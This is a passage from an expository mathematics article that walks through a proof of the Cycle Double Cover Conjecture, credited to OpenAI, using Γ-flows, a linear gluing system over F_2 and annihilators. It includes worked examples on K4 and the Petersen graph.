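A nowhere-zero Γ-flow on a cubic graph is therefore an edge-colouring with seven colours in which the three colours at each vertex form a line. A proper 3-edge-colouring is the special case in which every vertex has the same line. In the K4 flow, the four vertices have four different lines, which are the ones that do not contain the unused point 111. Each of the other three lines consists of 111 and the labels of two edges that share no vertex, such as 001 and 110 for edges 12 and 34. Kintali includes this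 description to explain the name "Fano-line rule", but the proof uses only the equation z = x + y.

### From covering four times to covering twice

*Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles* (Jackson, Jaeger and Bermond, 1983) shows how to use this flow to cover every edge exactly four times. The method uses the dot product of two three-bit vectors, r·s = r1s1 + r2s2 + r3s3, calculated modulo 2. For each of the seven nonzero vectors r, let C_r be the set of edges e with r·f(e) = 1. At every vertex, the values r·f(e) add up to r·000 = 0, so C_r is an even subgraph. The vectors 100, 010 and 001 give F1, F2 and F3, and the other four give combinations of these.

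Each edge lies in exactly four of the seven subgraphs. Let x be the edge's label, and choose a vector q with q·x = 1. Adding q to a vector r changes r·x from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Pairing each r with r + q therefore divides the eight vectors of Γ into four pairs, each with exactly one member whose dot product with x is 1. None of these four members is 000, so each corresponds to one of the seven subgraphs.

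For the K4 flow, the vectors 100, 010, 001 and 111 give the four triangles, and 110, 101 and 011 give the three cycles of length four. The triangles form one of the double covers of K4 from earlier and the cycles of length four form the other, so the fourfold cover splits into two double covers here.

This never works for a snark. Suppose a nowhere-zero Γ-flow on a cubic graph leaves some nonzero label p unused. Consider the four vectors r with r·p = 1. For any label x other than 000 and p, exactly two of these four vectors have r·x = 1, because each of the four possible combinations of r·p and r·x occurs for two of the eight vectors. The four subgraphs C_r therefore cover every edge exactly twice, and by Jaeger's result on covers by four even subgraphs, the graph has a proper 3-edge-colouring. A snark has no such colouring, so every nowhere-zero Γ-flow on it must use all seven labels.

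No selection of the subgraphs C_r, even with repeats, covers every edge of the snark exactly twice. To see why, take one edge with each of the seven labels. Each C_r contains exactly four of these edges, because r has dot product 1 with exactly four of the labels, so the total number of times a selection covers them is a multiple of 4. Covering each of the seven edges twice would require a total of 14, which is not a multiple of 4.

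In 1992, Genghua Fan used Seymour's 6-flow theorem to show that every bridgeless graph has ten even subgraphs that together cover each edge exactly six times. Combining copies of this cover with copies of the fourfold one gives every even number from four upwards. Odd numbers are impossible for cubic graphs, because each even subgraph uses an even number of edges at a vertex, but covering each of the three edges there an odd number of times gives an odd total. The Berge–Fulkerson conjecture, which is still open, says that six even subgraphs, instead of seven, are enough for a fourfold cover of a bridgeless cubic graph. But until 2026, nobody had proved that every bridgeless graph has even subgraphs that cover each edge exactly twice. For a snark, such a cover requires even subgraphs other than the seven that come directly from the flow, and OpenAI's proof finds them by replacing each label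 with a pair of vectors.

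## Turning the flow into pairs of labels

A short lemma in OpenAI's paper describes the pairs that the proof needs. We now call f(e) the flow value of the edge e, and the two elements of its pair P_e the labels of e.

**Lemma 2.1.** Let G be a cubic graph without loops, and give every edge e a set P_e of two elements of Γ. If, at every vertex, each element of Γ belongs to either none or exactly two of the three pairs, then G has a cycle double cover.

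For each element s of Γ, let M_s be the set of edges whose pair contains s. Every vertex has degree 0 or 2 in M_s, so M_s consists of disjoint cycles. An edge with the pair {s, s′} belongs only to M_s and M_s′, so it lies on one cycle from each. The cycles from all eight sets together therefore contain every edge exactly twice.

Two different labels never give the same cycle. If s and s′ gave the same cycle, two edges at any vertex of that cycle would both have the pair {s, s′}. Any label on the third edge would then occur once or three times at that vertex, which contradicts the lemma.

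Oum proves a version for any graph without loops and any finite set of labels. It requires only that each label occur on an even number of edges at every vertex, which at a cubic vertex means zero or two. Geelen (2026) calls such an assignment an edge-bicolouring in *OpenAI's Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*. Every cycle double cover gives one, because we can label each edge with the two cycles that contain it. With no limit on the number of labels, finding the pairs is therefore the same problem as finding a double cover.

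Using only the eight elements of Γ as labels excludes some covers. For example, a construction described by Hušek and Šámal gives a cubic graph with 24 vertices and a double cover by nine cycles of length eight, every two of which share an edge. Cycles that share an edge need different labels, so this cover needs nine labels. The graph has other covers that need at most eight.

### Three-edge-colourings as a special case

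The pairs given earlier for a 3-edge-coloured cubic graph ({000, x} for red, {000, y} for blue and {x, y} for green) satisfy the lemma's conditions. M_000 consists of the red and blue edges, M_x of the red and green edges, and M_y of the blue and green edges, so the lemma gives the usual cover by two-colour cycles.

In this example, the same three labels occur at every vertex. A snark needs at least five even subgraphs, and therefore at least five labels, so the set of three must vary from vertex to vertex. The lemma allows this, and OpenAI describes the lemma's condition as a "suitably relaxed variant of a proper 3-edge-colouring".

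### The triangle at a vertex

At each vertex, the condition in the lemma forces the three pairs to be {p, q}, {q, r} and {r, p} for some labels p, q and r. The pairs have six places in total, and each label that occurs fills two of them, so exactly three labels occur. Each pair leaves out one of the three, and each label is missing from exactly one pair, so the pairs are all different. We can picture them as the sides of a triangle with corners p, q and r.

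Adding the two labels in each pair gives p + q, q + r and r + p. These sums are nonzero because the labels are different, and the three sums add up to 000 because each label appears twice. Any pairs that satisfy the lemma therefore give a nowhere-zero Γ-flow. OpenAI's proof goes in the opposite direction, starting with a flow f and finding pairs whose labels add up to f(e) on each edge e.

This is easy at a single vertex. Let a, b and c be the three edges at v, in any order, with flow values x, y and z = x + y. Let t be the label at the corner where sides a and c meet. The label at the other end of side a must then be t + x, and the label at the other end of side c must be t + z. Side b joins these two corners, and their labels sum to x + z = y, as required. The three labels are different because x and z are different and nonzero.

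| Edge at v | Flow value | Offset | Label pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | 000 | {t, t + x} |
| b | y | x | {t + x, t + z} |
| c | z | 000 | {t, t + z} |

The choice of t determines the triangle, so there are eight possible triangles at v, one for each element of Γ. Changing t adds the same vector to all the labels, which does not change the sum of any pair. We therefore call t the translation at v and write it as t_v when several vertices are involved.

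The offset g_{v,e} is the part of the label that does not depend on the translation. For each of the three edges, the pair at v is

{t_v + g_{v,e}, t_v + g_{v,e} + f(e)}.

For example, edge b has offset x and flow value y, so its labels are t_v + x and t_v + x + y = t_v + z.

The corners also show how cycles pass through the vertex. The label t occurs on edges a and c, so its cycle enters along one and leaves along the other. The cycle for t + x uses a and b, and the cycle for t + z uses b and c.

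### Making the two ends agree

Every edge has two ends, and the triangles there may give it different pairs. We can see this in the K4 flow from the previous section. At each vertex, we list the edges by the number of the vertex at the other end. At vertex 3, for example, a is the edge to vertex 1, b the edge to vertex 2 and c the edge to vertex 4. If every translation is 000, we get these pairs:

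| Edge | f(e) | Pair at the lower-numbered end | Pair at the higher-numbered end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 001 | {000, 001} | {000, 001} |
| 13 | 010 | {001, 011} | {000, 010} |
| 14 | 011 | {000, 011} | {000, 011} |
| 23 | 100 | {001, 101} | {010, 110} |
| 24 | 101 | {000, 101} | {011, 110} |
| 34 | 110 | {000, 110} | {000, 110} |

The two ends agree on edges 12, 14 and 34 but disagree on the other three, where their pairs have no label in common. Two different pairs for the same edge never share a label, because adding f(e) to one label of a pair gives the other. Each flow value therefore splits the eight elements of Γ into four separate pairs, and both ends of the edge must use the same one.

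To turn this into an equation, let A be one label that the triangle at u gives to the edge e = uv, and let B be one that the triangle at v gives to e. The pairs are {A, A + f(e)} and {B, B + f(e)}. They are equal exactly when A = B or A = B + f(e), that is, when A + B is 000 or f(e).

We can take A = t_u + g_{u,e} and B = t_v + g_{v,e}. The sum of the two offsets is the discrepancy d_e = g_{u,e} + g_{v,e}, so A + B = t_u + t_v + d_e. The two ends therefore agree exactly when t_u + t_v + d_e is 000 or f(e).

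An unknown bit ε_e lets us express both possibilities in one linear equation. The product ε_e f(e) is 000 if the bit is 0 and f(e) if the bit is 1. The condition becomes t_u + t_v + d_e = ε_e f(e), or, since addition and subtraction are the same in Γ,

**t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e.**

Each edge has one such equation, and together these equations form the gluing system. The flow and the chosen edge orders determine f(e) and d_e, while the translations t_v and the bits ε_e are unknown. Parallel edges have separate equations, each with its own discrepancy and bit.

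Every vector equation consists of three equations in bits. For edge 13 of K4, the offsets are 001 at vertex 1 and 000 at vertex 3, so the discrepancy is 001. The flow value is 010. If we write t_v,i for the i-th bit of t_v, the three equations are

- t_1,1 + t_3,1 = 0
- t_1,2 + t_3,2 + ε_13 = 0
- t_1,3 + t_3,3 = 1

We can always satisfy the middle equation by choosing ε_13. The other two hold exactly when t_1 and t_3 have the same first bit and different third bits. Every edge similarly imposes two conditions on the translations at its ends. Oum writes the system using only these conditions, without the bits ε_e. For each edge, he takes two different nonzero vectors r with r·f(e) = 0 and requires that r·(t_u + t_v) = r·d_e for both.

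In a solution of the gluing system, the triangles at the two ends of each edge e give the same pair, and we define P_e as that pair. The three pairs at every vertex are the sides of a triangle, so they satisfy the condition of Lemma 2.1, which gives a cycle double cover. Conversely, any pairs that satisfy this condition and sum to f(e) on each edge e come from a solution, because the eight translations include every possible triangle at a vertex.

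For a 3-edge-coloured graph, we can use the three colours as the flow values and, at every vertex, take a to be the red edge, b the green edge and c the blue edge. Each edge then has the same offset at both ends, so every discrepancy is 000. Setting every translation to 000 and every bit ε_e to 0 is therefore a solution, and it gives the pairs described earlier.

### Solving the system for K4

In the K4 example, the discrepancies are 001 on edge 13, 011 on edges 23 and 24, and 000 on the other three. Adding the same vector to every translation does not change any sum t_u + t_v, so we can start with t_1 = 000. The equations for the three edges at vertex 1 then leave two choices for each of the other translations:

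- t_2 is 000 or 001
- t_3 is 001 or 011
- t_4 is 000 or 011

For edge 23, t_2 + t_3 must be 011 or 111. Of the four combinations, only t_2 = 000 with t_3 = 011 works. For edge 24, t_2 + t_4 must be 011 or 110, so t_4 must be 011. For edge 34, t_3 + t_4 must be 000 or 110, and it is 000. The system therefore has exactly one solution with t_1 = 000.

Adding 010 to every translation gives another solution, t_1 = t_2 = 010 and t_3 = t_4 = 001:

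| Edge | t_u + t_v | d_e | t_u + t_v + d_e | ε_e | P_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 0 | {010, 011} |
| 13 | 011 | 001 | 010 = f(e) | 1 | {001, 011} |
| 14 | 011 | 000 | 011 = f(e) | 1 | {001, 010} |
| 23 | 011 | 011 | 000 | 0 | {011, 111} |
| 24 | 011 | 011 | 000 | 0 | {010, 111} |
| 34 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 0 | {001, 111} |

On edge 13, for instance, vertex 1 gives the labels 010 + 001 = 011 and 010 + 011 = 001. Vertex 3 gives the same pair in the opposite order, 001 + 000 = 001 and 001 + 010 = 011, so the bit ε_13 is 1.

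Each label that occurs gives one cycle. The label 001 occurs on edges 13, 14 and 34, which form the triangle 1–3–4. The label 010 gives 1–2–4, the label 011 gives 1–2–3 and the label 111 gives 2–3–4. These are the four faces of the tetrahedron, and every edge lies on two of them. The labels 000, 100, 101 and 110 do not occur on any edge.

There are eight solutions, one for each choice of t_1. They all give the same four triangles with different labels, so this flow cannot produce the other double cover of K4, which consists of three cycles of length four. That cover uses only three labels, so its pairs have three different sums, while the flow used here has six different values. The other cover comes from a flow that is a 3-edge-colouring.

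### A symmetric choice of labels

OpenAI's offsets treat edge b differently from a and c, although the order of the edges is arbitrary. Geelen and Oum avoid this by measuring the labels from a different point. The three corners of the triangle belong to the set {t, t + x, t + y, t + z}, and t + y is the only element of this set that is not a corner. If we call it p, then t = p + y, and the three corners are p + x, p + y and p + z. The pairs become

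- {p + y, p + z} for edge a
- {p + x, p + z} for edge b
- {p + x, p + y} for edge c

Each edge's two labels are now the flow values of the other two edges, with p added to both. The corner missing from an edge e is p + f(e). Geelen calls p the vertex potential. Hušek and Šámal use the same labels and observe that p is the sum of the three corners, since (p + x) + (p + y) + (p + z) = p.

This gives a quick way to find the potentials in the K4 solution. The labels at vertex 1 are 001, 010 and 011, so p_1 = 000. The same calculation gives p_2 = 110, p_3 = 101 and p_4 = 100. These values agree with the formula p = t + y. At vertex 2, for example, the translation is 010 and edge b is 23, which has flow value 100, so p_2 = 010 + 100 = 110.

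The condition for the two ends of an edge e = uv to agree also becomes symmetric. Choose any other edge e′ at u and any other edge e″ at v. One label of e at u is p_u + f(e′), and one label at v is p_v + f(e″). The ends agree exactly when

p_u + p_v + f(e′) + f(e″) is 000 or f(e).

We can choose either candidate edge as e′. Their flow values differ by f(e), so switching between them only swaps the two permitted results. The same is true of e″.

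Oum states the condition in this form and doesn't need to order the labels. Geelen writes it as an equation with an unknown bit, as do Hušek and Šámal, so they have to decide which label comes first. To decide this, they arrange the three edges at each vertex in a circle and use the flow value of the next edge. This still involves an arbitrary choice, but it treats the three edges alike.

In K4, we can choose e′ and e″ so that every bit is 0. For an edge ij, we take another vertex k and use the edges ik and jk as e′ and e″. The corner missing from ik at vertex i is the label of the face that does not contain k, and so is the corner missing from jk at vertex j, so the two labels are equal. For edge 13 and k = 2, they are 000 + 001 = 001 and 101 + 100 = 001, the label of the face 1–3–4.

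We can see what changes when we reorder the edges in the smallest cubic graph without loops, which has two vertices, u and v, joined by three parallel edges with flow values x, y and z. With the symmetric labels, p_u = p_v is a solution because the other two edges have the same flow values at both ends of each edge. With OpenAI's offsets, t_u = t_v is a solution if we list the edges in the same order at both vertices. If we exchange the first two edges at v, the discrepancies become y, x and 000, and the solution is t_u + t_v = z. If we keep t_u unchanged, the pairs stay the same. In any cubic graph, reordering the edges at a vertex changes the translations and the bits but not the double covers we can obtain from a given flow.

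OpenAI's version shortens one calculation in the later proof that the gluing system has a solution. Two of the three offsets at each vertex are 000, so only edge b contributes when we add up the terms that contain offsets.

### Why a solution is not automatic

The gluing system has as many equations as unknowns. A cubic graph with n vertices has 3n/2 edges. Each edge gives three equations in bits, so there are 9n/2 equations. The translations contain 3n unknown bits, and the ε_e add another 3n/2, so there are also 9n/2 unknowns. For K4, there are 18 equations and 18 unknowns.

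Having equal numbers of equations and unknowns does not guarantee a solution. Suppose we keep the flow fixed and allow any vectors as the discrepancies d_e. Each assignment of values to the unknowns solves the system for exactly one choice of discrepancies. Adding any of the eight vectors to all the translations leaves that choice unchanged, so a choice that has a solution has at least eight. There are as many assignments as choices, so at most one choice in eight has a solution.

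For example, the equations have no solution if the K4 flow stays the same but the discrepancy is 001 on edge 13 and 000 on every other edge. With t_1 = 000, the equations for edges 12, 13 and 23 force t_2 = t_3 = 001. The equation for edge 14 allows t_4 to be 000 or 011, so t_2 + t_4 is 001 or 010. But the equation for edge 24 requires t_2 + t_4 to be 000 or 101.

These discrepancies cannot come from the triangles at the four vertices, whatever order we choose for the edges. To prove the conjecture, we have to show that a solution always exists when the discrepancies do come from such triangles.

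## Why the equations always have a solution

The gluing system has as many equations as unknowns, but we can add any three-bit vector to all the translations without changing a left-hand side. At least three equations therefore have left-hand sides that are sums of other left-hand sides. If the right-hand side of such an equation is the same sum, the equation adds nothing new. If it is not, the equation contradicts the others. OpenAI's second lemma says that a contradiction never happens:

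**Lemma 2.2.** The gluing system has a solution for every cubic graph without loops, every nowhere-zero Γ-flow on it, and every ordering of the edges at each vertex.

### How a system can fail

The equations p + q = 1, q + r = 1 and p + r = 1 have no solution over F_2, although any two of them do. Adding all three shows why. Each unknown occurs twice on the left and cancels, while the right-hand sides add up to 1, so the sum is 0 = 1. Every failure over F_2 is of this kind:

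**Criterion.** A system of linear equations over F_2 has no solution exactly when some of its equations add up to 0 = 1.

If some of the equations add up to 0 = 1, no values can satisfy them all. Kintali uses Gaussian elimination to prove the converse: if no values satisfy all the equations, some of them add up to 0 = 1. We choose an unknown that occurs in some equation, set that equation aside, and add it to every remaining equation that contains the unknown, which removes the unknown from them. We repeat this until the remaining equations contain no unknowns. Each is then either 0 = 0 or 0 = 1. If one of them is 0 = 1, we are done, because each is a sum of original equations. Otherwise, we can solve the equations we set aside, starting with the last. In each one, we set any other unknowns that don't have a value yet to 0 and solve for the unknown we chose.

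We can therefore prove Lemma 2.2 without finding a solution, by showing that whenever equations are added up so that all the unknowns cancel, their right-hand sides add up to 0.

### Annihilators

Each edge e has three equations, one for each bit. We can record which of them we want to add in a vector η_e of Γ. For example, η_e = 101 selects the first and third equations, and η_e = 000 selects none. Adding the selected equations is the same as taking the dot product of η_e with both sides of the vector equation for e = uv:

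η_e·t_u + η_e·t_v + ε_e (η_e·f(e)) = η_e·d_e.

We now add these equations for all edges and ask when the unknowns cancel. The bit ε_e occurs only in the equation for e, so it cancels exactly when η_e·f(e) = 0. The translation t_v occurs in the equations for the three edges a, b and c at v, where its terms add up to (η_a + η_b + η_c)·t_v. If the vector in brackets has a 1 in some position, the bit of t_v in that position remains. All the unknowns therefore cancel exactly when

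- η_e·f(e) = 0 for every edge e, and
- η_a + η_b + η_c = 000 at every vertex, where a, b and c are its edges.

An annihilator is a family of vectors η_e with these two properties. After the unknowns cancel, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is the sum of η_e·d_e over all edges. By the criterion, the gluing system has a solution exactly when this sum is 0 for every annihilator.

The second property makes an annihilator a Γ-flow, although it may be 000 on some or all edges. Hušek and Šámal therefore call it an annihilator flow. Neither property involves the discrepancies, so the annihilators depend only on the graph and the flow f. Changing the order of the edges at a vertex affects only the right-hand sides of the equations.

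### Eight annihilators for every flow

The cross product gives some annihilators explicitly. Modulo 2, the cross product of w = (w1, w2, w3) and f = (f1, f2, f3) is

w × f = (w2f3 + w3f2, w3f1 + w1f3, w1f2 + w2f1).

For any vector w in Γ, let η_e = w × f(e) for every edge. In the dot product of w × f with f, each of the terms w1f2f3, w2f1f3 and w3f1f2 appears twice, so the result is 0 and the first condition holds. Because the cross product distributes over addition, the three vectors at a vertex with flow values x, y and z add up to w × (x + y + z) = w × 000 = 000, which is the second condition.

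For a nonzero f, the product w × f is 000 only if w is 000 or f. To see this, suppose f1 = 1 (the other cases are similar). If the last two coordinates of w × f are 0, then w3 = w1f3 and w2 = w1f2, so w is w1 times f. The eight choices of w therefore give eight different annihilators. If w and w′ gave the same one, (w + w′) × f(e) would be 000 on every edge, so either w = w′ or every edge would have the flow value w + w′. The second case is impossible because the edges at a vertex have different flow values.

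In the K4 flow used so far, w = 100 gives η_e = (0, f3, f2), which is 010 on edges 12 and 24, 001 on edges 13 and 34, 011 on edge 14 and 000 on edge 23. These vectors select six of the 18 equations. The table gives the right-hand sides of those six equations for two sets of discrepancies. One set comes from the triangles, and the other is the invented set from the end of the previous section, which had 001 on edge 13 and 000 on every other edge.

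| Equation | Left-hand side | Right-hand side from the triangles | Invented right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 12, second bit | t_1,2 + t_2,2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 13, third bit | t_1,3 + t_3,3 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge 14, second bit | t_1,2 + t_4,2 + ε_14 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 14, third bit | t_1,3 + t_4,3 + ε_14 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge 24, second bit | t_2,2 + t_4,2 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge 34, third bit | t_3,3 + t_4,3 | 0 | 0 |
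| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every unknown in the second column occurs exactly twice, so the unknowns cancel when the six equations are added. With the invented discrepancies, the sum is 0 = 1, so that system had no solution. With the discrepancies from the triangles, the sum is 0 = 0.

K4 has no other annihilators for this flow. Hušek and Šámal show that whenever the gluing system has a solution, it has exactly as many solutions as there are annihilators. This is because the system has as many equations as unknowns, so the number of independent ways to cancel the left-hand sides equals the number of independent ways to change the unknowns without changing the left-hand sides. We found eight solutions for this flow, so it has exactly eight annihilators.

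Other flows can have more annihilators. Suppose the flow on K4 is a 3-edge-colouring with the values x, y and z = x + y, and let q be the nonzero vector orthogonal to all three. Setting η_e = q on the edges of a triangle and η_e = 000 on the other edges gives an annihilator, as does the same construction with any even subgraph in place of the triangle. K4 has eight even subgraphs, including the empty one. If w is a fixed vector other than 000, x, y and z, adding the family w × f(e) to each of these eight annihilators gives eight more. The system has 16 solutions, eight for each of the two double covers of K4.

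For a general graph we have no list of all the annihilators, so the proof has to work from the two conditions alone.

### One bit for each vertex

The discrepancy of an edge e = uv is the sum of its offsets at the two ends, so η_e·d_e = η_e·g_{u,e} + η_e·g_{v,e}. We can therefore add up the right-hand side vertex by vertex. The contribution of a vertex v is the sum of η_e·g_{v,e} over its three edges. In OpenAI's choice of offsets, the edges a and c have offset 000 and the edge b has offset x, the flow value of a. The whole contribution of v is thus the single bit

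λ_v = η_b·x.

This bit turns out to depend on something much simpler, namely how many of the three vectors at v are nonzero.

**Vertex parity lemma.** For every annihilator and every vertex v, λ_v is 1 if an odd number of the vectors η_a, η_b and η_c are nonzero, and 0 otherwise.

The proof uses the nine dot products of η_a, η_b and η_c with x, y and z. By the first condition on an annihilator, η_a·x, η_b·y and η_c·z are 0. Since x + y + z = 000, the three products in each row of the table below add up to 0. Since η_a + η_b + η_c = 000, the three products in each column do too.

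| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| η_a | 0 | λ_v | λ_v |
| η_b | λ_v | 0 | λ_v |
| η_c | λ_v | λ_v | 0 |

Each row and each column has one entry that we know to be 0, so its other two entries are equal. We start from η_b·x = λ_v. The second row then gives η_b·z = λ_v, the third column gives η_a·z = λ_v, the first row gives η_a·y = λ_v, the second column gives η_c·y = λ_v, and the third row gives η_c·x = λ_v. So all six other entries equal λ_v. This also shows that λ_v does not depend on the order in which we listed the edges.

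Suppose first that λ_v = 1. Every row of the table contains a 1, so all three vectors are nonzero, and the number of nonzero vectors is odd.

Now suppose that λ_v = 0. Then η_a, η_b and η_c are all orthogonal to both x and y. As we saw with the fourfold cover, each of the four combinations of r·x and r·y occurs for exactly two of the eight vectors r, so exactly two vectors are orthogonal to both x and y. One is 000, and we call the other q. Each of η_a, η_b and η_c is therefore 000 or q. Since they add up to 000, q must occur an even number of times, so either none or exactly two of them are nonzero. This proves the lemma.

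At vertex 1 of K4, the flow values are 001, 010 and 011 on edges 12, 13 and 14, and q is 100. Eight combinations of vectors satisfy both conditions there:

| η_12 | η_13 | η_14 | λ_1 | Nonzero vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 000 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 | 0 | 2 |
| 010 | 001 | 011 | 1 | 3 |
| 010 | 101 | 111 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 001 | 111 | 1 | 3 |
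| 110 | 101 | 011 | 1 | 3 |

The three vectors must add up to 000, so exactly one nonzero vector is impossible. The lemma also rules out three nonzero vectors when λ_v = 0, and two when λ_v = 1.

### Counting every edge twice

The right-hand side is the sum of the bits λ_v. By the lemma, each λ_v has the same parity as the number of edges at v with nonzero η_e, so we can replace it with that number. The sum then counts each edge with nonzero η_e twice, once at each end. If there are m such edges, the total is 2m, which is 0 in F_2.

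The right-hand sides therefore add up to 0 for every annihilator. No sum of equations in the gluing system can give 0 = 1, so the system has a solution. The pairs of labels at the two ends of every edge then agree, and Lemma 2.1 turns them into a cycle double cover. The reduction to cubic graphs extends the result to every bridgeless graph, which proves the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

In the K4 example with w = 100, only edge 23 has η_e = 000. All three edges at vertices 1 and 4 therefore have nonzero vectors, but only two do at vertices 2 and 3. The bits λ_v for vertices 1 to 4 are then 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 0 modulo 2. Adding the number of nonzero vectors at each vertex gives 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10, because each of the five edges with a nonzero vector is counted once at each end.

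We can check the result another way for the annihilators from the cross product. If w is nonzero, η_e is 000 only on edges with flow value w, so λ_v = 1 exactly at the vertices with no such edge. No two edges with the same flow value share a vertex, so the edges with value w cover an even number of vertices. A cubic graph also has an even number of vertices, because three times this number is twice the number of edges. Therefore, λ_v = 1 at an even number of vertices.

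The invented discrepancies gave a sum of 1, which is why they cannot come from triangles at the vertices of K4.

### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The vertex parity lemma depends on the flow being nowhere-zero because its proof uses the fact that only one nonzero vector is orthogonal to both x and y, which requires x and y to be different and nonzero. Suppose the flow values at a vertex were 000, 001 and 001. The vectors 100, 010 and 110 are all orthogonal to 001 and add up to 000, so they would satisfy both conditions on an annihilator. The lemma would then be false, because all three vectors are nonzero but λ_v = 010·000 = 0.

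The same step works only if the labels have at most three bits. With four bits, three nonzero vectors would be orthogonal to both x and y. These three vectors sum to zero, so they could again occur together at a vertex with λ_v = 0.

Degree three matters because it makes the order of the edges irrelevant. At a vertex of degree four, we could try to use the sides of a quadrilateral instead of a triangle. Take two vertices u and v joined by four parallel edges e1, e2, e3 and e4 with flow values x, y, x and y. At u, we go round the quadrilateral in this order, and at v we exchange the last two edges:

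| Edge | Flow value | Pair at u | Pair at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | x | {t_u, t_u + x} | {t_v, t_v + x} |
| e2 | y | {t_u + x, t_u + x + y} | {t_v + x, t_v + x + y} |
| e3 | x | {t_u + x + y, t_u + y} | {t_v + x, t_v} |
| e4 | y | {t_u + y, t_u} | {t_v + x + y, t_v + x} |

Each label still occurs an even number of times at each vertex. The pairs of e1 agree only if t_u + t_v is 000 or x, and those of e2 agree only if it is 000 or y. The translations t_u and t_v must therefore be equal, but then the pairs of e3 and e4 disagree. Using the same order at both vertices would have worked, so vertices of degree four would require a way to choose good orders, whereas any order works for cubic graphs.

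The graph must also have no loops, so that each edge has two different ends and its equation contains two different translations. Kintali points out that this part of the proof doesn't require the graph to be connected or bridgeless. Bridges affect only whether the flow exists.

### How OpenAI, Geelen and Oum finish the proof

OpenAI treats the left-hand sides of the gluing system as a linear map L from choices of translations and bits to lists of vectors, with one vector for each edge. The system has a solution exactly when the list of discrepancies d is in the image of L. The paper checks this using linear functions rather than by adding up equations. A linear function assigns a bit to every such list so that the sum of two lists gets the sum of their bits. If d is not in the image, some linear function is 0 on the whole image and 1 at d. We can construct one by adding d to a basis of the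 image, extending the result to a basis of the whole space, and setting the function to 1 at d and 0 at every other basis element. If d is in the image, no such function can exist.

OpenAI replaces the vectors η_e here with linear functions from Γ to F_2, which form the dual space of Γ. The two versions are equivalent because every such function is the dot product with exactly one vector. The rest is a shorter form of the calculation above. OpenAI computes the three functions only at x and y, since these values determine the value at z. For λ_v = 1, the pairs of values are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so none of the functions is zero.

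Geelen argues by contradiction. If the system had no solution, some of its equations would add up to 0 = 1, which gives an annihilator whose right-hand side is 1. His circular order makes each edge's offset the flow value of the next edge, so each of the three edges at v contributes λ_v. Since 3λ_v = λ_v in F_2, the total at v is λ_v, the same as before.

This choice also lets us write the right-hand side as a sum over edges. An edge uv contributes λ_u + λ_v, which is 1 exactly when one of its ends has λ = 0 and the other has λ = 1. Let X be the set of vertices with λ = 0. The right-hand side is then the parity of the number of edges that leave X. Each of these edges has a nonzero η_e, because the dot product of η_e with the offset at the end outside X is 1. So deleting all edges with η_e = 000 removes none of them. After the deletion, every vertex in X has degree zero or two, so the sum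 of the degrees in X is even. Edges inside X count twice in this sum, so an even number of edges leave X. The right-hand side is therefore 0, which is the contradiction. In the K4 example, X consists of vertices 2 and 3, and the four edges that leave it are 12, 13, 24 and 34.

Geelen's argument needs slightly less than the full parity lemma, because he never has to count the nonzero vectors at vertices outside X. Hušek and Šámal instead look only at the vertices with λ_v = 1. If we delete the edges with η_e = 000, these vertices have degree three and all the others have degree zero or two. Every graph has an even number of vertices of odd degree, so the bits λ_v add up to 0 modulo 2.

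The system that Oum solves has no bits ε_e and only two equations for each edge, so it has 3n equations in 3n unknowns. For K4, that is 12 of each instead of 18. He writes the system as a matrix equation At = b, which has a solution exactly when b is in the column space of A, the set of all sums of its columns. The left null space of A is the set of vectors y whose dot product with every column of A is 0. Oum shows that the column space consists of exactly the vectors orthogonal to every vector in the left null space. The definition of the left null space implies that the column space is contained in this set, and both have dimension equal to the rank of A.

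The vectors in this left null space correspond to the annihilators. The two equations for e come from vectors orthogonal to f(e), so any combination of those vectors is also orthogonal to f(e), and only the condition at the vertices remains to be checked. The two offsets that Oum allows for each edge at a vertex contribute the same bit, because they differ by f(e) and η_e·f(e) = 0.

Oum's version of the criterion holds over any field and in any dimension from two upwards, and OpenAI's duality argument does not depend on graphs. In all these versions, only the calculation at a vertex is specific to cubic graphs and three-bit labels. Each version then extends that calculation to the whole graph by a count that uses the fact that each edge has two ends. None of them gives a formula for the translations, but solving the equations by elimination finds them for any particular graph and flow.

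## The proof carried out on the Petersen graph

K4 was easy to cover without the new proof. The Petersen graph, the smallest snark, is a better test and still small enough for us to check every step by hand. It needs no reduction because it is already cubic and has no loops.

We still call the inner vertices w0 to w4, but we rename the outer ones u0 to u4 because v now stands for an arbitrary vertex. Indices are modulo 5, so u5 is u0. The 15 edges are the outer edges u_i u_{i+1}, the spokes u_i w_i and the inner edges w_i w_{i+2}.

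### A flow chosen to give a tidy answer

The proof works for any nowhere-zero flow, but most flows on this graph lead to irregular numbers. We therefore work backwards from a double cover we already know, which consists of six pentagons. Hušek and Šámal observe that a labelled cover yields a flow if we give each edge the sum of the labels of its two cycles.

We give the outer pentagon the label 000 and the pentagon through the outer edge u_{i−1}u_i the label L_i, where

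L_0 = 001, L_1 = 010, L_2 = 011, L_3 = 100 and L_4 = 101.

The flow is then

- f(u_{i−1}u_i) = L_i on the outer edges
- f(u_i w_i) = L_i + L_{i+1} on the spokes
- f(w_i w_{i+2}) = L_i + L_{i+3} on the inner edges.

| i | Outer edge | Flow value | Spoke | Flow value | Inner edge | Flow value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | u4u0 | 001 | u0w0 | 011 | w0w2 | 101 |
| 1 | u0u1 | 010 | u1w1 | 001 | w1w3 | 111 |
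| 2 | u1u2 | 011 | u2w2 | 111 | w2w4 | 010 |
| 3 | u2u3 | 100 | u3w3 | 001 | w3w0 | 110 |
| 4 | u3u4 | 101 | u4w4 | 100 | w4w1 | 110 |

All seven nonzero vectors occur, as they must on a snark. The vector 001 occurs on three edges and each of the others on two.

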